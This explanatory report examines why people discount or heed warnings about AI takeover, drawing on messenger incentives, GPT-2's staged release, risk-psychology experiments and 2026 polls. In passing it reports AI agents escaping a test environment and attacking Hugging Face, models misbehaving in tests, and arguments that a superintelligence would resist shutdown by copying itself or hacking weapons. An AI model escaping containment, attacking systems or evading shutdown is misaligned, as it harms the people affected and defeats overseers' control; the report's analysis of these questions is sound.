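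The results may also become outdated quickly. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The agents' failure in August could still reflect a real weakness, because a computer can't check whether a research question was worth asking in the way it can check a proof. But the proof weakens one reason for doubting the warnings, which is that AI can't do original work.

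### Vague scenarios and popular arguments

Bremmer complains that the case for extinction is vague. When pressed on how AI would end humanity, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, suggested a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. Bremmer thinks such events could kill people without ending civilisation. Vagueness can also hide how many things have to go wrong. If a disaster requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, the chance of all five happening is only about 3%, although other routes to the same disaster would add to the total risk.

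Some vagueness is unavoidable when someone warns about an opponent more capable than they are. A beginner playing a chess champion can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them. But this comparison assumes that the more capable opponent exists and wants to win, and a sceptic about AI may doubt both.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues restated three arguments from newspapers and blogs as explicit premises, tested each argument, and concluded that none gives a compelling reason to discount the risk. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the group has a stake in the question.

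Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of this. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Another common argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human recklessness, error or malice, so it would be enough to reduce those. Swoboda and colleagues reply that finding out which human failings matter most may require research on AI takeover. Neither argument gives much reason to think that a takeover is unlikely, because the first is about whether the warnings do harm and the second is about where to spend money.

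Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs and fail to switch it off. They could intervene at each point, which is a reason to think the catastrophe less likely. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would foresee attempts to stop it and might copy itself elsewhere or hack its way to weapons. They think it is more promising to stop before anyone builds one, but this requires developers to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading company joined the proposed pause in 2023.

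Swoboda and colleagues' answer about the later checkpoints depends on their definition of a superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including planning and persuasion. It follows almost automatically from this definition that a superintelligence would get past human defences. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise and call superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. Swoboda and colleagues also set out to test popular arguments, so their verdict does not cover the stronger doubts about base rates and untested mechanisms.

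### Messengers who gain from alarm

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng lists several ways to benefit from fear of AI. Large companies can use it to burden smaller competitors with regulation. Founders can use it to attract investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be very valuable. Some people begin with mild warnings, enjoy the attention and become more extreme. Bremmer adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a slower pace would suit companies struggling to finance and build data centres.

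Sincere warnings can also be biased. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many researchers enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. Such researchers would be quick to warn of danger whether or not it was real.

The table applies the earlier calculation to four kinds of messenger, always with a prior of 5%. The probabilities are invented.

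| Who warns | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert with nothing to gain | 0.9 | 0.3 | 14% |
| A company that profits from alarm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.6% |
| A company that usually plays down risks | 0.3 | 0.05 | 24% |
| A particular employee, by resigning | 0.2 | 0.02 | 34% |

It isn't clear which of the two companies an AI developer resembles. Swoboda and colleagues observe that executives in the tobacco and energy industries typically played down the risks of their products, and that warning of catastrophe is a risky way to avoid regulation because it gives politicians a reason to regulate. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators. A company that wanted to spread alarm would have had little reason to use such agreements.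 But the incentives that Ng and Bremmer describe are real. A company's general statement that future AI could be catastrophic is easy to make and should probably change few minds. A specific claim that outsiders can check is better evidence, whoever makes it.

A resignation is better evidence because few people would give up a good job for publicity. It shows that the person is sincere, though they can still be wrong. How the listener came to hear of it also matters. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning even if there is no danger. The chance that at least one does so is about 86%. News that somebody has resigned would then raise a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to less than 6%, even if real danger were certain to cause a resignation. The 34% in the table applies only to an employee whom the listener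 had picked out in advance. For other employees, it is more useful to know how many left and whether their work gave them special knowledge.

The number of people giving a warning can also mislead, because their warnings may not be independent. After Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned in November 2026 that people might lose control of self-improving AI, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to speak up before Congress acted (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Two independent warnings from experts like the one in the table would raise belief from 5% to 32%, but if the second expert merely repeats the first, belief should stay at 14%, the level after one warning. People at the leading AI companies read the same papers and sometimes move from one company to another, so their warnings are only partly independent.

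Fears that employees express in private are harder to explain as marketing. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies' most capable internal models can be safely released. Ng himself cautions that it is hard to guess any particular person's motives and prefers to argue about the merits.

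### GPT-2 and alarms that come too early

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in plausible prose, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. Many accounts, including The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), recall that the company called the model "too dangerous to release", but the announcement was more tentative.

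OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. In a survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public, so there was little to gain by then from withholding the full model.

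Some AI researchers thought OpenAI's caution was wise, while others called it a publicity stunt. The warning was probably a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, since The Decoder reports that the feared harms never materialised. The lack of misuse before November is weak evidence, because the public did not yet have the full model, but anyone could download it after that. OpenAI was right, though a few years early, to warn that language models would make deceptive text easy to produce, since spammers and fraudsters now use far better models. The precaution delayed the full release by nine months.

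Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, think that premature alarms do lasting damage. In *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they name the problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. They say that the most easily alarmed person always raises the alarm first, and too early, so others correctly dismiss it. By the time the technology has improved enough to justify the concern, people have learned not to take it seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that this is happening with deception by AI, because researchers have grown used to seeing it in systems too weak to do much harm.

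If false alarms do make people discount later warnings, part of that reaction is reasonable, because someone who has heard a false alarm should trust that messenger less. But it is a mistake to assume that the danger has stayed the same, since each new model may be more capable than the last. People could also use this idea to excuse any number of failed warnings, because they can always say that the latest one was merely early. Yudkowsky and Soares support the idea with examples but do not measure how often people react this way.

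In at least one case, an early alarm did not stop people from listening to a later one. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* reports that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted in 2019 that the world needed time to prepare for GPT-2. In April 2026, as head of Anthropic, he announced that the company would hold back Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The company giving the warning again had something to gain. LiFO's *Είναι το Mythos της Anthropic τόσο έξυπνο και δυνατό που καταντά επικίνδυνο;* notes that Anthropic planned eventually to charge its partners five times as much for Mythos as for its earlier model Opus. But this time Amodei could point to thousands of flaws the model had found, including one unnoticed for 27 years, and Apple and Google, a direct competitor, joined the effort to fix them.

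## Which habits of mind make people discount unfamiliar dangers?

Psychologists have found habits of thought that can lead people to discount a danger even when the evidence for it is good. People may also have good reasons to doubt a warning, such as a messenger who profits from alarm. Most of the psychologists' experiments concern gambles, storms, illness and epidemics rather than AI, and some have held up much better than others when researchers repeated them.

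### Rare events that people have never seen

A parent who reads that a vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000 may worry more than a doctor who has vaccinated hundreds of children without seeing a seizure. The risk is the same, but the parent learned about it from a description and the doctor from experience.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), compared reading the odds with learning them from experience. They asked 100 students in Haifa to choose one option from each pair they were shown, for points worth about two cents each. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, each of which showed one random outcome per press. They could press each button as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real. The table shows four of the six choices.

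| Gamble | Sure alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after pressing the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |

The choice in the first row most resembles a rare disaster. Most students who had read about the 10% chance of a large loss paid to avoid it, while most of those who had pressed the buttons took the risk. In all four rows, the students who learned from experience chose as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was.

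Small samples explain much of this. The typical student pressed each button about seven times, and an outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven presses 48% of the time. Across the six choices, 78% of students saw the rare outcome at a lower rate than its true probability.

The finding has replicated well. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and again found a gap, caused mostly by small samples. The gap averaged 36 percentage points in 2004, but in the pooled data it was 18.7 points when one option was safe and 7 when both were risky (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021, *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*).

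Psychologists still disagree about what happens when people have seen a rare event as often as its probability predicts. Wulff and colleagues found that some of the gap remained, but Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that it reversed once they had allowed for biased samples. If Glöckner and colleagues are right, people who learn from experience discount rare events because they have seen too few of them, not because they reason badly about them.

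Outside the laboratory, it can take a very long time to see enough cases to learn about a rare danger. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that if a vaccine causes seizures in two children out of 10,000, a doctor must give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing one. Nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. By one simple rule for learning from past frequencies, a resident can be more than 99.9% sure after 20 quiet years that tomorrow will be quiet too. Because that prediction will be right almost every day, experience is a poor guide to whether to move.

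Safe experience can also weaken a later warning. Hertwig and Wulff report that people give less weight to a warning that follows a run of safe outcomes than to one that comes when they start making a decision. Most people who hear that AI might take over have already used chatbots many times without serious harm. They have learned a good deal about chatbots that way, but almost nothing about what a far more capable system would do.

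### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project whose decisions led to success, failure or a near miss, depending on the version. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and rated both differently from the one whose mission failed.

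In another part of the research, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a storm that might break its wheels. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2011 that 75% of participants who knew the rover had come through earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

Some reassurance was reasonable, since surviving a storm is evidence, though weak, that the wheels are sturdy. A rover with a 40% chance of breaking down in each storm would still survive three in a row about 22% of the time. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the chance of failure.

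Dillon and Tinsley found a similar effect with hurricanes in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015). People who read about an earlier near miss that did no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who read about no near miss. The effect disappeared when the story drew attention to harm.

Evidence from a different team is less favourable, because near misses made people slightly more cautious. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students chose a house on a simulated map in each of 400 rounds. Disasters sometimes struck, and the map showed which houses were damaged. When a disaster hit a student's own house, the proportion who moved in the next round rose by 45 to 53 percentage points. After a near miss, when a disaster hit neighbouring houses but spared the student's, the proportion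 rose by 8 to 14 points.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Dillon argues in *Close encounters* that a near miss makes people more careful if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, and less careful if they see it as one they avoided. A student looking at blackened houses next door could hardly miss how close the disaster had come.

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a test environment attacked Hugging Face. One person may conclude from this that companies cannot reliably contain their systems, and another that a system can escape without doing much damage.

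People who evacuate before a hurricane that narrowly misses them may treat the warning as a false alarm, even though it was a near miss. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who had evacuated before Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. The researchers expected a cry-wolf effect, in which people would respond less to the next warning. They found no evidence of one, and the needless evacuations played only a minor role in decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year. It is therefore far from certain that early alarms about AI will make people ignore later ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

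### Growth that speeds up

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and at that rate the index would reach 22,026. Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and that explaining exponential growth to them did not help.

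People do notice that such a series is growing, but they use too small a multiplier. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarise the earlier results in a formula. If the true multiplier for each year is e^b, people act as if it were

α × e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. For the pollution index b is 1. Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would multiply by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and would predict about 400 instead of 22,026.

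Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), found that people made much smaller errors when a series fell than when it rose, though only about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave answers that met the statistical standard. People do even better with straight lines. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias.

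In March 2020 Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans tended to assume, wrongly, that coronavirus cases were growing in a straight line. Participants told to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and supported social distancing more strongly. This suggests that instruction can help after all, at least when the subject is familiar and urgent.

That people underestimate exponential growth is among the best-supported findings in this field, but low predictions are not always mistakes. The "correct" answer assumes that growth will continue at the same rate, and Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most real growth eventually runs into limits. A participant who doubted that pollution would rise nearly 150-fold in five years may have based that doubt on knowledge of how pollution actually grows.

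*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public over AI, uses this bias to explain why people dismiss scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself. The bias may be part of the explanation, but the paper does not test this. It also applies only to people who accept that AI's abilities will grow exponentially but misjudge where that growth leads. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy over decades, have a different view of how fast technology spreads, and teaching them about multipliers would not change it.

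### Large numbers of deaths

People's concern often does not rise in proportion to the number of victims. In an American survey published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. One explanation is that people imagine a single oil-soaked bird and name a sum that matches how they feel about it.

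The economist Richard Carson reviewed surveys of this kind in 1997 and found that in most of them, respondents offered to pay more for larger benefits. Such total indifference to scale therefore seems unusual, though payments often rise much less than the benefits do.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people which difference was greater: between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of humanity, or between that catastrophe and one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued, using a similar example, that the second difference is much greater, because extinction also prevents every future generation from existing. Fewer than a quarter of participants who read the standard version agreed.

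Whether people thought extinction was uniquely bad depended heavily on what Schubert and his colleagues drew their attention to. More people thought so when the victims were zebras, when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, or when the question reminded them of the long-term consequences. Most people agreed with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad when humanity would lose a very good future. The researchers concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths. They found the basic pattern in both American and British samples.

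This may not be an error, since philosophers disagree about how much the absence of future people matters. Participants thought extinction should be prevented, and the researchers did not ask them how likely it was. So the result may help explain why voters rank a warning of extinction alongside warnings of other disasters, but not why they would disbelieve it.

*Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an excerpt from a 2018 draft by AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, lists insensitivity to scale among the biases that could affect AI developers. Critch points out that it could lead them to overestimate the danger as well as underestimate it.

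### "It won't happen to me"

In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 American college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average they rated themselves about 20% less likely than others to suffer the bad events, such as a heart attack or divorce, and about 15% more likely to enjoy the good ones, which can't be true of the group as a whole. In a second study, students who read lists of other students' advantages became less optimistic about themselves, which suggests that people think of reasons they might be safe and forget that others have reasons too.

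Researchers have found this pattern many times, and Critch cites two meta-analyses of it. But in 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed that the usual method can produce the pattern even if nobody is biased. Suppose 5% of people will get a disease, and everyone knows whether they will get it. The 95% who won't would correctly rate their risk as 100% below average. The others face 20 times the average risk, but if the scale stops at five times the average, they can't say so. The average answer would then be 75% below average, although every answer was as accurate as the scale allowed. A large part of the measured effect could come from the questionnaire, though Harris and Hahn did not show that people are unbiased.

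Even if people do tend to believe they are safer than average, that bias would have little to do with extinction, because extinction would kill everyone. It could matter more for smaller harms, such as losing a job, and inside AI companies. Critch suggests that developers may believe their own system is safer than their rivals', or that it would never harm the people who built it.

### Unwelcome conclusions

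Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. It is hard to demonstrate, because two people who disagree about evidence may have started with different beliefs. In 2014 Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested for it by giving Americans the same scientific statement about rising temperatures and varying only the policy that went with it. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement indicated when the proposed solution was government regulation, compared with 55% when the solution relied on the free market.

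Which policy is best has no bearing on how much the planet will warm, so the Republicans appeared to be rejecting a problem because they disliked the solution. But they may have inferred from the call for regulation that the message came from people who wanted regulation anyway and would exaggerate the problem to get it. If so, their reasoning was sensible, even if they applied it too broadly.

In 2019, Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found that liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to judge information more favourably when it supported their politics. The average effect was modest, with a correlation of about 0.25, and some of it could reflect different starting beliefs.

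Motivated reasoning can also make people believe warnings too readily. Someone who already wants to restrict large technology companies has a motive to accept that AI is dangerous, and a researcher who has spent ten years on AI safety has a motive to think the work was needed.

### Does the thought of death make people look away?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer another explanation for indifference to warnings of extinction. They cite terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people anxious and lead them to defend their existing view of the world. They infer that most people will actively dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

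The evidence for the theory once looked strong. In a typical experiment from 1994, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked American students to write about their own death or about a neutral subject. The students then read one essay that praised the United States and another that criticised it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the author who praised their country. In 2010, Brian Burke and colleagues reviewed the field, combining 277 experiments, and found a fairly large average effect.

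The average effect across published experiments will be too high if researchers tend to publish only their successes. The replication project Many Labs 4 therefore repeated the 1994 experiment at 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers, and others worked from the published description. The effect did not appear under either condition, so the organisers could not learn whether expert advice makes a replication more likely to succeed. Defenders of the theory have disputed which laboratories and participants the analysis should include. The organisers concluded that the original result either was a false positive or depended on conditions that nobody fully understands or that no longer exist.

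Even if the 1994 result were reliable, it would not support Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, because the students who wrote about death were rating the writers of two essays about America, not responding to a warning. Their ratings differed, but experiments that test frightening messages directly suggest the opposite of what Trippenbach and colleagues argue. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people, and found that messages designed to frighten, most of them about health, generally changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour modestly.

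There is little good evidence that the public fails to respond to warnings about AI because people avoid thinking about death, though some people surely do avoid it, just as some of the hurricane survivors avoided thinking about the storm. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about extinction performed worse than messages about jobs and children, but this could have many causes.

### When people fear the unfamiliar

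People sometimes rate an unfamiliar danger above familiar ones. In research that Paul Slovic summarised in *Science* in 1987, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Both groups put nuclear power first. A group of experts on risk put it 20th, below swimming and bicycles. The experts' rankings followed estimates of annual deaths much more closely than the other groups' rankings did.

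Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable or deadly they seemed. The ratings fell into two clusters. One, which they called dread, combined a lack of control with the potential for catastrophe and death. The other, the unknown, covered hazards that were new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Nuclear accidents scored high on both. Dread was more closely linked than the unknown to how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, so a hazard that is merely new may not cause much alarm.

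Later researchers have found much the same two clusters. Lennart Sjöberg objected that the strong correlations come from averaging many people's answers, and that these qualities explain only about a fifth of the differences between individuals. Ratings also don't measure behavior. Liang and colleagues provide some evidence about behavior from their simulated map, which had two dangerous villages with different kinds of disaster. In one, a disaster struck every 100 rounds on average and hit 90% of the houses. In the other, disasters came ten times as often and hit 9%. Any given house faced the same risk in both. After their first disaster, 52% of students left the village with rare, large disasters, while 28% left the other.

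Fear of large disasters can itself cause deaths. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result.

Alarm can also reinforce itself, as the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). A few people express fear of a hazard, and others who know little about it take their fear as evidence of danger. News reports supply vivid examples, which are easy to remember and so make the danger seem more likely. As concern spreads, people who privately doubt the danger keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Campaigners can start this process deliberately, and politicians find it hard to resist.

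One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old chemical dump. Fear spread there from 1978, the authorities relocated hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed a law to clean up toxic waste across the country. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the evidence of harm to residents was much weaker than the public believed. But they chose cases in which they thought the alarm was excessive, so their examples cannot show how often cascades exaggerate a risk. *Late lessons from early warnings* has a similar weakness, because it focuses on cases in which the alarm was justified and so cannot show how often warnings turn out to be right.

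Calm can also spread from person to person. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley had smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. Only 10% did when two other people in the room, who were secretly working for the researchers, noticed the smoke and kept writing. A student new to this situation had little to go on except how the others behaved. People deciding whether to worry about AI are in a similar position, and their friends and colleagues may look calm only because everyone else does.

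### What decides which way people err

People can react very differently to two dangers depending on their past experience of each, as happened in South Korea. Hertwig and Wulff note that North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and that most South Koreans learned not to worry about the tests, which had done them no harm. But when the coronavirus appeared, South Korea reacted faster and more forcefully than most other countries. In 2015 it had gone through a frightening near-epidemic of another coronavirus, MERS, which the authorities had handled badly.

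A bad experience can make people overly cautious, but the effect often fades. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who drove more carefully for two months after a severe collision, then began to take more risks in the third. In another study, of about 1,300 settlements, people moved away from rivers after a major flood, but the next generation moved back.

People tend to give a rare danger too much weight if they have only read about it, and too little if they have lived alongside it without harm. When they have both a description and experience, they often rely more on the experience. Dangers that could kill many people at once also cause more fear, as do near misses with visible damage.

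These findings do not clearly predict how people will weigh the risk of AI takeover. A person who reads that there is a 15% chance of losing control of AI has a description of the odds, which should lead them to overweight the risk. But the same person may use AI every day without trouble, which should lead them to underweight it. Many warnings give no probability, and nobody has experienced a takeover. Hertwig and Wulff say that research on the gap between description and experience does not cover cases where people have neither experienced a danger nor been told its odds.

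Hertwig and Wulff argue that experts and the public often disagree because they have had different experiences of the same risk. Researchers at AI companies see unreleased models, including ones that misbehave in tests, while the public sees finished products. This could make the researchers more worried even if neither group is reasoning badly. But Critch suggests that developers who work with a system every day may come to believe it is safe, citing a meta-analysis of 208 experiments in which people came to like things more simply by seeing them repeatedly.

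## How have the public and AI researchers responded to warnings about AI?

Pollsters can ask whether people think AI is dangerous, or how much it matters to them compared with other problems. The answers can differ because someone can believe a warning about AI and still care more about the price of food. By the autumn of 2026, most Americans said they were worried about AI, but they still ranked the economy, healthcare and war above it.

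### How many people are worried

Several organisations polled Americans in September and October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown.

The share of people who fear that AI threatens humanity depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A survey of about 2,100 adults for the American news outlet Politico, described in Kommersant's *Politico*, offered several levels of risk. A poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, asked whether various harms were a "high risk".

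| Answer | Who asked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico | 63% |
| A high risk that the growth of AI will lead to human extinction | ABC News and The Washington Post | 33% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico | 17% |

These answers are compatible, because people can worry about something they think is unlikely. The 17% in the last row are much more pessimistic than Hinton, who guesses 10 to 20%. Some of them may have chosen the most extreme answer without much thought, but some members of the public clearly give the warnings more weight than the experts who issue them do.

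More people worry about nearer harms. In the poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but even more worry that people will use the models to harm others.

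Many people also want the government to act. In an AP-NORC (2026) poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). But few want to stop AI altogether. Most people polled by CBS News thought the United States must develop it faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down.

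### Before and after the summer of 2026

Polls can show whether the events of that summer changed people's minds only if they asked the same question before and after. Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% said yes in the poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August one was about as large, the three-point rise could easily be chance. The August poll also came after the attack on Hugging Face, so the comparison mainly reflects any response to September's warnings. Most people had noticed those warnings, since 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

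Over a longer period, concern rose more, but only among liberals. In 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Two dates are too few to tell how much of the rise came after July.

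Liberals and conservatives had the same three years of evidence, so something else must have affected how they responded to it. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, and his supporters may trust him more than they trust AI companies. Liberals may find it easier to believe in a danger that he dismisses. But in the AP-NORC poll, about half of Republicans also said AI is developing too fast, and CBS News found that views did not closely follow party.

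### How AI ranks among other problems

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in this and other polls, about 60% said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

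No ranking from the same five countries shows whether AI has since moved up, but American polls suggest it has not reached the top. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation* (Shepard, 2026) reports that economic issues dominated the Pew Research Center's list of national problems in April 2026. In late October, after the summer's events, voters' top priorities in a Gallup poll were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

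One survey seems to contradict this, but it didn't make people choose between their fears. In April 2026 Chapman University asked 1,221 Americans about their fears, and two fears about AI made the top ten. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that harm to politics came third, at 51.9%, and harm to the economy seventh, at 49.7%. Chapman ranks fears by how many people have them, so a person who is afraid of 20 things is counted once for each.

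The same survey found that 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. Using AI without coming to harm may have reassured the weekly users, as living near a quiet volcano reassures residents. Or people who fear AI may avoid using it.

People who rank AI low among election issues may still believe the warnings about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and added: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Voters who feel this way have little reason to put AI first at an election, especially as few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling it.

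Even the fear of losing work looks weaker when people are asked about their own jobs. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete. That was seven points more than a year earlier, but far below the 65% who saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. Both answers can be reasonable, because AI could eliminate many jobs while most workers keep theirs.

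### Which messages make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would get people to act. They are not neutral about the answer, since two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation and their paper argues for a public campaign to regulate AI.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The aim was to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

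Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it was the weakest theme in every group.

This method can only rank messages against each other. One theme would have come last whether all 18 messages had persuaded people to sign a petition or none had. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence can change a theme's average a lot. A single message about an AI therapist that had made its user doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health.

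The test is useful to campaigners, but it cannot show how many people discount the warning about extinction because they think it is false. A mother might think that extinction is quite possible but choose the message about children because she knows what she would ask her representative to do about that issue. Someone else might choose the message about jobs because extinction seems absurd. Both choices would lower the score for existential risk, though only the second reflects disbelief.

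### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

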